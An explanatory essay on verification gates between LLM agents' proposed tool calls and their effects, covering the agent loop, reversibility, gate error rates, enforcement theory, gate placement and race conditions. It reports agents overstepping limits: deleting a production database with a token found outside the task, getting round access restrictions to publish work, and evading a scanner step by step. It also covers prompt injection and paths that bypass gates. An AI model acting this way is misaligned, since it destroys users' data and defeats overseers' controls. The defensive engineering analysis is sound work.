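# Verification gates between an LLM's output and its actions

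## From a model's output to an effect in the world

A verification gate is a check that runs after a language model proposes an action and can block the action before it takes effect. Unlike a monitor, which only records or scores behaviour, a gate holds the action until the check is complete. Banks have long used a similar check for large transfers, which one employee enters and a second must sign before the money moves. Gates became necessary for language models when programmers connected them to file systems, mail accounts, payment services and company web servers.

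A language model only receives and produces text. If it writes "delete the old backups", no backup is deleted unless another program reads those words and acts on them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." Engineers call the program that acts on the model's output the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from a company that hosts openly available models, describes the harness as the loop that keeps calling the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. An agent is a language model run in such a loop, able to call tools and see their results.

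### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, traces the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model generates a response. If the response is a message for the user, the turn is over. If it contains a tool call, say a request to run the function `shell` with the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file), the harness parses the request, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. In pseudocode:

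```
context = instructions + tool_list + user_request
loop:
    output = model(context)            # text, nothing more
    call = parse(output)               # does it contain a tool call?
    if call is none:
        return output                  # a plain answer ends the turn
    result = run(call)                 # the effect happens here
    context = context + output + result
```

Every line except `run(call)` seems only to move text. That line can delete a file or send an email. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the line can run hundreds of times between one user message and the next.

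Tools that run on the model provider's own computers are an exception. Anthropic usually completes web searches and code execution on its servers before the developer's program receives the response, which contains both the call and its result. In those cases, a gate in the developer's harness runs too late to block the operation.

For the rest, the place for a gate is between parsing and running:

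```
context = instructions + tool_list + user_request
loop:
    output = model(context)
    call = parse(output)
    if call is none:
        return output
    verdict, reason = gate(call, context)
    if verdict is ALLOW:      result = run(call)
    else if verdict is DENY:  result = "not run: " + reason
    else:                     result = escalate(call)
    context = context + output + result
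```

The gate returns a verdict. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a fuller version of this loop in *Agentao*, based on a harness they built. Its gate has three possible verdicts: ALLOW, DENY, and PROMPT, which asks the surrounding application or its user to confirm. The harness rejects a malformed proposal with an error message before it reaches the gate. The paper reports no measurements, so it is a good guide to building such a system but not evidence of how much harm one prevents.

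Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has much the same set of verdicts. Its users can install hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points, and Anthropic's reference for them lists blocking, allowing and escalating to the user. It also mentions deferring a tool call so that a user can resume the session later, which is in effect a "delay" verdict. In Anthropic's kit for building other agents, a hook can also change a call's arguments before it runs. This is convenient, but the resulting action is one that the model did not propose and the user may never have seen.

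"Escalate" can mean that the harness hands the blocked action to a person or replaces it with a safe fallback, a less harmful action chosen in advance. It may also trip a circuit breaker, which stops the whole stream of actions until someone resets it.

When a gate denies a tool call, the denial goes back into the context as text, and the model continues from there. Jin and colleagues give as a reason that some model interfaces require a result for every tool call, even one that never ran. They also use that result to tell the model not to attempt the same thing by other means. The model may not follow this instruction, so the gate still has to check the next call.

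### Plain answers as actions

In the second listing, a plain answer is still returned by `return output` without passing through the gate. This is harmless as long as nobody acts on the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has achieved. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. That distinction is right for grading an agent, but the report can itself affect people. A traveller who reads it may cancel another booking, and if the new reservation doesn't exist, they have neither.

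A small-claims case from British Columbia shows how such reliance can cause a loss. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $1,630.36 and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy excluded applications after travel, as another page of its website stated. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot caused this loss through its answer alone, without running a tool. Air Canada never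 explained what sort of chatbot it was, so the case concerns reliance on automated text in general and may not involve a language model.

A program may also read the model's answer. Jin and colleagues describe an agent that a scheduler starts at a fixed hour to write a digest of the day's changes unattended. The prompt requires the last line of the agent's final message to give the digest's path and item count. A second program parses that line and reports success to the scheduler; if the line is missing, the run fails with an explicit error. The line is plain text, but it triggers an action as a function call would. A check that covers only the line's format would miss an incorrect item count.

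Whether an output counts as an action depends on who or what relies on it. If a customer or a program relies on it, the `return` line needs a gate as much as the `run` line does.

### Reversibility and blast radius

A file deleted by mistake can be restored from a backup in a few minutes, but an email sent to a customer by mistake can't be unsent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines an action *a* as reversible if some inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists such that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. An action is irreversible if nothing compensates for it, or if compensation would take too many resources. Actions that do not change the world, such as reading a file, form a third class, which the paper calls "idempotent" (in ordinary computing, the word means that doing a thing twice has the same effect as doing it once). The paper also separates the agent's context from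 the state of the world. The harness can always delete lines from the context, but deleting the record of an email does not unsend the email.

*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each step is, from 0 to 1. A step with a true inverse scores *w*, a weight attached to the recorded relation between the step and its inverse. A step that can only be compensated for scores *w*(1 − loss). For example, if cancelling a hotel room forfeits a fifth of its price and the designer therefore sets the loss at 0.2, the booking scores 0.8 when *w* is 1. Some steps keep their score only while a condition holds, such as being within a refund deadline, and drop to 0 afterwards. Steps that permanently consume something or have side effects outside the system score 0 from the start.

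Harness builders face the same boundary between inside and outside. *L3M* (2026) sorts tools into four tiers, from read-only to irreversible, and computes each tool's tier from the hardest-to-undo effect it may have. A tool's author may declare a tier that is harder to undo than the computed one, but the harness refuses to start if the declared tier is easier to undo. *L3M* warns that restoring the agent's own state "cannot recall what the world already saw". *Parallax* (2026) has the system save enough state before any destructive action to roll it back, but acknowledges that this may not work for sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services. It recommends human approval before those actions. That seems right, because when an action can't be undone, only a check beforehand can help.

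Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of tool calls made through the company's public interface appeared to be irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls, the traffic came from only one company, and the researchers could not tell real actions from tests. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 tool calls in a turn would make two or three irreversible ones.

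Reversibility does not measure how much damage an action can do if it is wrong, which engineers call its blast radius. The two vary independently. An email to one customer with a misspelt name is irreversible but hardly matters. A bad network setting may take a hospital's booking system offline for everyone, even though an administrator can restore the old setting in a minute. Restoring it does not recover the appointments missed during that minute.

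### The two error rates

A gate can err by letting a harmful action through or by blocking a harmless one. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. An invented count shows how to compute them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and "blocks" stands for any verdict other than "allow":

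| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 931 | 49 | 980 |

The gate allows 5 of the 20 harmful actions, a false-negative rate of 25%, and blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a gate when harmful actions are rare. This gate returns the right verdict for 946 of the 1,000 actions, while one that allowed everything would be right for 980 and have a false-negative rate of 100%.

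Because harmful actions are rare, even a gate with a modest false-positive rate can feel like a nuisance. In the table, 49 of the 64 blocked actions were harmless, so about three in four blocks were false alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a second model judges the agent's calls. The account defines the two rates in the same way and observes that they trade off in practice. A stricter gate catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Neither rate measures blast radius, so a missed deletion of a production database counts the same as a missed deletion of a scratch file. Somebody also has to decide what "harmful" means before either rate can be measured.

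### Why a proposed action may be wrong

Anthropic's engineers list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager initiative.** The agent understands the user's goal and goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began to search configuration files for other access tokens.
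- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges the blast radius. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch of the code for its own.
- **Planted instructions.** A file, a web page or the output of a tool contains text that directs the agent away from the user's task and towards an attacker's. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

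In all four cases, the engineers' response is to block the action. This spares them from having to determine the cause first, which is often hard even afterwards. In another entry in their log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This could be called overeagerness or an honest mistake. Since the call to delete and the loss to the job's owner would have been the same either way, a gate only needs to establish that the user never named that job.

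A gate may not be able to determine from the call alone whether an action is wrong, because that can depend on what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, where colleagues might have been using them. The same command would have been correct if the user had asked the agent to delete those remote branches. To judge such cases, a gate needs the user's request as well as the command.

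## How a gate differs from a monitoring dashboard

An engineer who watches an agent's tool calls scroll down a screen may spot a harmful one, and so may a program that scores each call and plots the scores. Neither is a gate. A gate has three properties:

1. The action waits for the gate's verdict.
2. The gate runs before the action takes effect.
3. If no verdict comes, a rule fixed in advance determines what happens to the action.

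A system can wait for a check that runs only after the effect, or run a check before the effect without waiting for it. A harness may hold back the results of a provider-run web search until a check approves them, but the search has already happened. A check that runs alongside an action may usually finish first, but the action doesn't wait for it. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, input guardrails, which check the user's request, start at the same time as the model by default. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. If the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the model waits, and only then is the guardrail a gate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the waiting version where starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the parallel version where speed matters more.

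A gate's rule for a missing verdict matters because the model that judges the calls may time out, or the human reviewer may be asleep. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the gate fail closed, so the action stops if the review times out. Arcjet, a company that sells such checks, makes this a setting. According to its *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the tool does not run if the check cannot complete and the developer has set `on_guard_error` to "deny". In the same documentation, Arcjet tells developers not to signal a denial by raising an error, because the kit's default error handler may suppress it. A gate that fails open also meets the definition, but it gives no protection during an outage.

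A monitoring dashboard has none of the three properties. The agent can act without it, it displays actions after they have begun, and if it crashes, the actions continue even though nobody decided they should. An empty screen may mean nothing is wrong or the recorder has stopped.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. The small company makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back. Railway, which hosted the database, later published its own account.

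In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes the agent working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. It needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The request named the function `volumeDelete` and the volume that held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane is the only source for that figure, the staging task and the token's original purpose.

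Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's web control panel held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the API erased them immediately.

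The two accounts conflict over tokens and backups. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion had only made these backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. On Monday 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, which supports Abdelwahab on the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's post.

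By then his customers had already been through a Saturday of disruption, which recovering the database could not undo. Crane said that people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them, and that he spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane's post became known for the agent's "confession". He asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. This text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model given a record of a disaster and asked to explain it will generate a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the computation that produced the earlier call. The agent also said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, which may be true, but the confession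 cannot establish it. The deletion request and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and they are enough to show that nothing made the deletion wait. Crane similarly calls written instructions to a model "advisory, not enforcing". He wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner.

Railway's control panel and API already handled deletion differently before the PocketOS incident. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns another customer's volume, deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the control panel. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes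 deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours, known as a soft delete. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

### The timing argument

Nobody at PocketOS could have read an alert and acted on it in nine seconds. The general argument for gates over monitors runs as follows:

1. A harmful action does its harm at some time *t*(harm) after it begins.
2. An alert prevents the harm only if *t*(detection) + *t*(response) < *t*(harm), where the response is a person's.
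3. Agents can take some irreversible actions for which *t*(harm) is shorter than that sum.
4. For those actions, therefore, an alert to a person cannot prevent the harm, and something else has to hold the action up.

The conclusion follows, but each premise needs some qualification.

The first premise treats harm as a single event, when it often accumulates. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion at Railway itself in October 2026. The intruder's first exploit came at 07:28 on 20 October. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours later, and the unauthorised access lasted about 26 hours in all. The intruder obtained and decrypted stored customer settings from at most 1.85% of workspaces, roughly 100,000 of them. An alert cannot recall a secret already copied, but in an attack that lasts a day, a faster alert may leave the intruder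 with fewer secrets. The premise therefore suits a single deletion better than a long series of actions.

The second premise is true of prevention, but an alert can also help with repair. Crane notified Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. That was too late to prevent it, but the sooner a host knows about a deletion, the sooner it can start looking for a copy of the data.

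Repair after the fact helps much less when an action discloses information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and submitted its method to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

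*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report, describes a monitor inside OpenAI that rates the severity of each agent interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and alerts human investigators to possible anomalies. An action early in a long interaction may therefore have taken effect hours before anyone looks at it. The report describes real-time blocking as a long-term goal.

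Automating the response would remove the human delay, but the system would still have to detect the problem first. In the PocketOS case, there may have been less than nine seconds to act, because killing the agent would not have recalled the request once Railway's API had accepted it. A check on the agent's side had to act before the agent sent the request.

### Undo windows

The main reply to the timing argument is that *t*(harm) can be increased. Railway's soft delete raised it from seconds to 48 hours. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to flag a deletion, a person then has 47 and a half hours to reverse it. Even a response as slow as the one to the October intrusion would fall within the 48 hours, although delaying deletion doesn't help when secrets have been copied.

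The window for restoring deleted data helps only if someone knows it is open. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, according to a support reply in meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Even so, 48 hours may be too short for a small company. If the window opens on Friday afternoon, it closes on Sunday afternoon, and an owner who doesn't check email over the weekend will find the link on Monday, after the data is gone.

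Delays also have drawbacks. The customer in that thread had successfully deleted a volume, but it still appeared in listings, so they thought the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), another thread on the forum, Railway's support bot explains that the window cannot be shortened, which is inconvenient for anyone with a good reason to erase data immediately. But the window would offer little protection against an agent that could shorten it.

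This reply is right, and it makes monitoring far more valuable wherever a delay is possible. But it does not show that monitoring alone is enough, because the window has the three properties of a gate: permanent erasure waits, a person can object before it happens, and a fixed rule says that it goes ahead after 48 hours if nobody does. Railway in effect built a gate into the host that allows erasure by default, and the restoration email lets a person overrule it.

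Such a window is possible only when somebody controls the last step. A host can keep a deleted disk for two days, and a mail program can hold an outgoing message for half a minute, but once a message reaches another company's server, the sender can no longer delay it. Backups are not a reliable substitute for a window. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports the loss of months of work on a finished season. If the report is accurate, the production could not recover its data as PocketOS did.

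### Borderline cases

**An alert that pages someone who can kill the session** is a monitor, because the agent continues to act until that person responds. Sometimes nobody does. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital did not act on automated warning emails before its ruinous software failure in 2012. Such an alert can still be worth having for slow harms, since *t*(response) may fall to a few minutes. If the harness suspends the agent as soon as it sends the page, and keeps it suspended until someone answers, the arrangement is a gate for the agent's later actions.

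OpenAI built a trajectory monitor after several runs of one model showed the limits of checking actions one at a time. In one run, the model published its contest entry. In another, a scanner blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model got around the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. The new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions so far, which OpenAI calls the trajectory, for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

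OpenAI does not say whether each action waits for the monitor to finish its review. If it does, the monitor is a gate that also takes earlier actions into account. If the monitor runs while the agent keeps working, it acts as a circuit breaker, because the action that triggers the alarm may already have taken effect and the pause can stop only later ones.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay, so the false-negative rate can't be calculated from this result. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it could run, so its low severity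 seems partly due to luck.

Engineers often run a new gate in log-only mode for a few weeks, so that it records "deny" but the harness runs the call anyway. During those weeks the gate is a monitor, because its verdict doesn't affect whether the call runs, even if the harness waits for it. This is a sensible way to estimate the false-positive rate before the gate can interrupt anyone's work. It reveals little about what the agent will do after a real denial, because the agent never receives one. Colleagues may also see the word "gate" in the configuration and assume that it is blocking calls.

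### Patterns across many actions

Monitors also catch problems that a gate checking one action at a time would miss. Suppose a customer-service agent may grant refunds of up to $50 without approval. A gate checks each refund against the limit and correctly allows 200 refunds of $40. The company has now paid out $8,000, perhaps to one customer with several accounts, and the loss is visible only in the total.

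Drift is harder to see because even the total may look normal on any given day. The same agent might grant refunds in 2% of conversations in January and 9% in June, after small changes to its prompt or a new version of the model. Drift can also occur within a single session. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and trained the long-running model specifically to retain them. A monitor may detect drift by comparing this week with last month, or the tenth hour of a session with the first.

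The gate's denials are worth monitoring too. If a gate blocks 1% of calls one week and 12% the next, something has changed, even if every block was correct. Somebody may have edited a rule badly, an attacker may have planted instructions in a file that the agent reads, or the agent may be trying one route after another to a forbidden goal. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a barrier, while the long-running model often kept trying. If an agent behaves this way, repeated denials are a warning even when the gate blocks every attempt.

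### What a mechanism that can only halt can enforce

A gate can catch some of these patterns if it has a memory. The theory behind this is older than language models. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. One of his examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file, which might protect the file's contents. A mechanism with a single remembered fact can enforce it:

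```
file_read = false
before each step:
    if step is Send and file_read:   halt
    if step is FileRead:             file_read = true
```

This policy allows reading and sending on their own, so a check with no record of earlier actions could not enforce it. Similarly, a gate that keeps a running total of the day's refunds can stop the one that would take the total over $1,000.

Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, a technical term that is narrower than "safety" in ordinary speech. A policy is a safety property if every forbidden execution goes wrong after some finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can put it right. In symbols, let *P* be the set of permitted executions, and write σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of an execution σ. Then *P* is a safety property if

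σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*.

"Never send after reading" fits this definition because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" does not fit, because a customer who is still waiting might yet be served. A halting mechanism can't enforce this second rule, since stopping the seller after it takes payment doesn't make it deliver the service.

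An enforceable policy must be a safety property, but some safety properties cannot be enforced. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. No halting mechanism can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this limit into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and only observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. In one of the paper's examples, a policy forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The mechanism can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time, but it can observe both and block the logins, so the policy is enforceable. However, it cannot enforce a policy that every request must lead to a delivery within three units.

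The difference between gates and monitors corresponds to the formal distinction between controllable actions, which a mechanism can block, and observable actions, which it can only observe. Which kind an action is depends on where the mechanism runs. A developer's harness can block a shell command on its own machine, but it can only observe a search that the provider runs. A gate can therefore block only the actions that pass through it.

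Basin and colleagues also require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it prevents every forbidden execution (no false negatives), and transparent, meaning that it never stops a permitted one (no false positives). The theorems concern policies that a program can decide exactly. Real gates have to approximate policies such as "Do not delete anything the user would want to keep", which a program cannot decide exactly.

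The clearest limit of a gate that can only halt actions is that it cannot catch a failure to act. If a nightly backup job stops running, there is no proposed action to block, so every gate in the system can work perfectly while the newest backup becomes three months old. A monitor can catch this failure by checking for a new backup each night and raising an alarm when there isn't one.

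## Where the gate sits in the code path

A gate can check only the actions that pass through it. If a deletion reaches a database by another route, the gate doesn't check it, and the deletion doesn't appear in either of the gate's error rates. Harmful actions can therefore take effect every day even when the gate's false-negative rate is zero. Engineers need to measure coverage separately, as the share of an agent's possible routes to action that pass through the gate.

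The rule dates back to at least 1972, when advisers to the United States Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share a computer when any of them might be hostile. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. By 1975, computer scientists called checking every access "complete mediation". They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the user's authority might have changed since.

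These requirements carry over to agents. If an agent can edit the file containing its gate's rules, the gate is not tamper-proof. A large language model used as a gate cannot meet the size requirement, because nobody can test all of its behaviour. Complete mediation is perhaps the easiest requirement to take for granted. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that checks each call against formally verified rules. The paper assumes that no action can have an external effect without passing this check. That assumption is fair for studying the rules, but whoever installs such a gate has to ensure that it holds.

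### Four positions

The outermost usual position is a network gateway, a separate program that relays the harness's requests to tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents). A gateway can read the whole request, including the tool's name, its arguments and any metadata that the harness attaches, but it normally can't read the conversation. In the case of the old branches, it would have received the delete command without the user's message that showed which branches they meant. A gateway also misses calls to tool servers that the harness starts as local processes, and connections that the agent's code opens directly.

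A gate at the harness's dispatch point, where the earlier listing calls `gate(call, context)`, has access to the conversation as well as the call. Tools may come from the harness's own code, plug-ins, outside servers or sub-agents, and Jin and colleagues put them all under one permission system so that a new plug-in doesn't bring its own rules. Once a tool starts, the gate can't check the individual actions it takes. If an agent asks to run `./cleanup.sh`, the gate can check the command and even read the script, but it doesn't check each file deletion as the script runs.

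A check inside the tool or API runs in the program that produces the effect, so it applies whichever route the request took. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, holds back a deletion whether the request comes from a harness, a script or a person. A check here can also read the current state of whatever is about to change. However, the service usually has no information about what the user asked the agent to do, and it can check only its own operations. The agent's owner may also be unable to add one. PocketOS, for example, could not have added a delay to Railway's API.

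The last position is the kernel, the part of the operating system that a program must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces policies there because checks on tool calls miss actions that bypass the tool layer. The agent declares the policy, such as running the tests before committing code, and receives an explanation when the kernel blocks something. However, an agent that has misunderstood its task may declare the wrong policy. The reported overhead is 1.9% to 8.4%.

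A kernel gate covers many actions but has little information about what each one means. It receives a file path or a network address, without the tool's name, the session or the contents of the message. A request to delete a disk and a request to list disks may both look like a connection to the same host. The kernel also serves every other program on the machine, so the gate has to separate the agent's actions from theirs.

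### How much each position covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) quantifies these differences. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect, and eight designs for placing a control, from no control to one in the kernel. For each combination, it classifies the path as checked if it crosses the control, prevented if a separate barrier such as a network filter blocks it, or bypassed if it meets neither. The table counts only outcomes that don't depend on how a deployment is set up.

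| Design | Paths checked | Paths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 0 |
| The same gateway, with direct outbound connections blocked | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | 0 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 |
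| Kernel | 13 | 0 |

Permission checks in the harness cover five paths: calls to tools that run in the harness's memory, programs that the harness starts, and calls to tool servers over HTTP or either of two kinds of local connection. A gate in the kernel misses the in-memory tools because they can run without making system calls. It may also miss jobs that the agent submits to a scheduler, depending on which kernel events it monitors.

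Five paths cross no enforcement point below the kernel in any of the designs:

- file and network operations that a tool's own code performs;
- requests that go through another program on the same machine;
- jobs handed to a scheduler or similar service;
- background processes that outlive the call that started them;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

The entry for a tool's own operations is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, and they accept that using these involves a tool call. A harness gate can at least check that call, though it can't track each operation the tool then carries out.

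Their conclusion that combining designs below the kernel adds information but no coverage also seems too strong. It is right for the five paths above. But they say that a gateway alone may check one tool's call to another tool's server, depending on the wiring, yet they count the same path as bypassed once harness permissions are added. The extra check seems unlikely to stop the gateway from working.

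None of the eight designs puts the check inside the tool or API. This matters when reading the table, because a direct connection that bypasses every gateway still reaches the service. If the service has its own check, that check still applies to the action.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through a real harness under each design. No language model took part, so every design received the same actions. A sensor in the kernel recorded what the machine did, and they compared this record with the control's log. They counted a denial only if the kernel record contained no trace of the denied action. They started each run only after the control had refused a test action.

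The results matched the analysis for the paths tested. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for tool calls over HTTP. Blocking outbound connections stopped both direct network actions. Harness permissions combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls in the workload but none of the other eight actions, which ran outside the dispatcher and wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials.

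The kernel run used the tool from *ActPlane*. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the seven tool calls and one network message of a type it did not monitor. This is almost the reverse of the harness result. If both controls had run together and performed as they did separately, they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

The seven actions and the 13 paths count different things, so they are not directly comparable. The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the outcomes for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. A control in the kernel could check 13 paths if it monitored every relevant event. An actual product monitors fewer events, and the one tested loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

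"Checked" also means only that the action crossed an enforcement point, so a gate that allowed everything would have the same coverage as one that judged perfectly. The researchers drew up the list of 15 paths by discussing candidates with two AI models until all sides agreed, and another team might split the paths differently or find one more. Some paths also carry more traffic than others. An agent that does nearly all its work through one HTTP tool server may be well served by a gateway that covers one path in 15.

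The list is most useful as an inventory in which an agent's owner records, for each path, which gate covers it or what closes it. Closing a path is often simpler than checking what passes through it. For example, an agent that only edits documents doesn't need a job scheduler, and removing its access leaves one less path to guard. For delegation, the inventory should record whether a sub-agent inherits the gate. Many deployments would have gaps to fill, since most of the controls that Toyoda and colleagues classified belong to the designs with narrower coverage.

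### A change between the check and the execution

An action can pass through the gate and still go wrong because the harness runs it later, when the facts behind the verdict no longer hold. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that promotes a data snapshot, so that other systems begin to use it:

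1. The agent reads the snapshot's record, which is at version 17 and shows that validation passed. It proposes to promote the snapshot.
2. The gate reads the same record, finds everything in order and returns "allow".
3. Another program validates the snapshot again. This time it fails, and the record moves to version 18.
4. The harness runs the promotion, and other systems start using a faulty snapshot.

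The gate made no mistake at step 2. To prevent the error, the check has to happen in the same indivisible step as the change. A database can do this if the conditions are part of the instruction that writes. In simplified form:

```
UPDATE snapshots
SET    promoted = true
WHERE  id = 42
  AND  validation = 'PASSED'
  AND  policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND  integrity = 'OK'
  AND  promoted = false
```

If validation has failed by the time the instruction runs, no record meets the conditions and the database changes nothing. A cruder method is to require that the version still be 17. The two methods differ when something harmless has changed:

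| Change before the write | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation fails; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter goes up; version becomes 18 | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere; version stays 17 | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues ran 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a real database and had another program make a change between the check and the write. A gate that read the record first and wrote separately let through unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no gate. No unsafe writes got through when the write itself included either a version check or a condition check. In the 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of writes and the condition check blocked none.

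The 45.5% is a worst case because the experiment forced a change into the gap every time. When other programs made changes at random moments, the separate check let through at most 0.2%, presumably because it ran immediately before the write. Agents often leave a much longer gap. For example, a person may approve an action in the evening and the harness may not run it until the next morning.

A version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When the database relied on the number the model copied into its proposal, 4.9% of decisions ended in unsafe writes. Some models often miscopied the number, and occasionally the record had since advanced to that wrong number, so the check passed. There were no unsafe writes when the harness itself tracked the version it had shown the model.

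A different weakness of condition checks is that they enforce only the conditions somebody thought to include. The researchers tried five hazards that their conditions left out, and the check let all five through every time. In one, the agent deletes a file record just as another program adds a reference to it in a different table. Adding the condition "and nothing refers to it" to the deletion worked when the reference was already complete, but failed in all 100 trials when the other program was still adding it. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock before starting, which raised its median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

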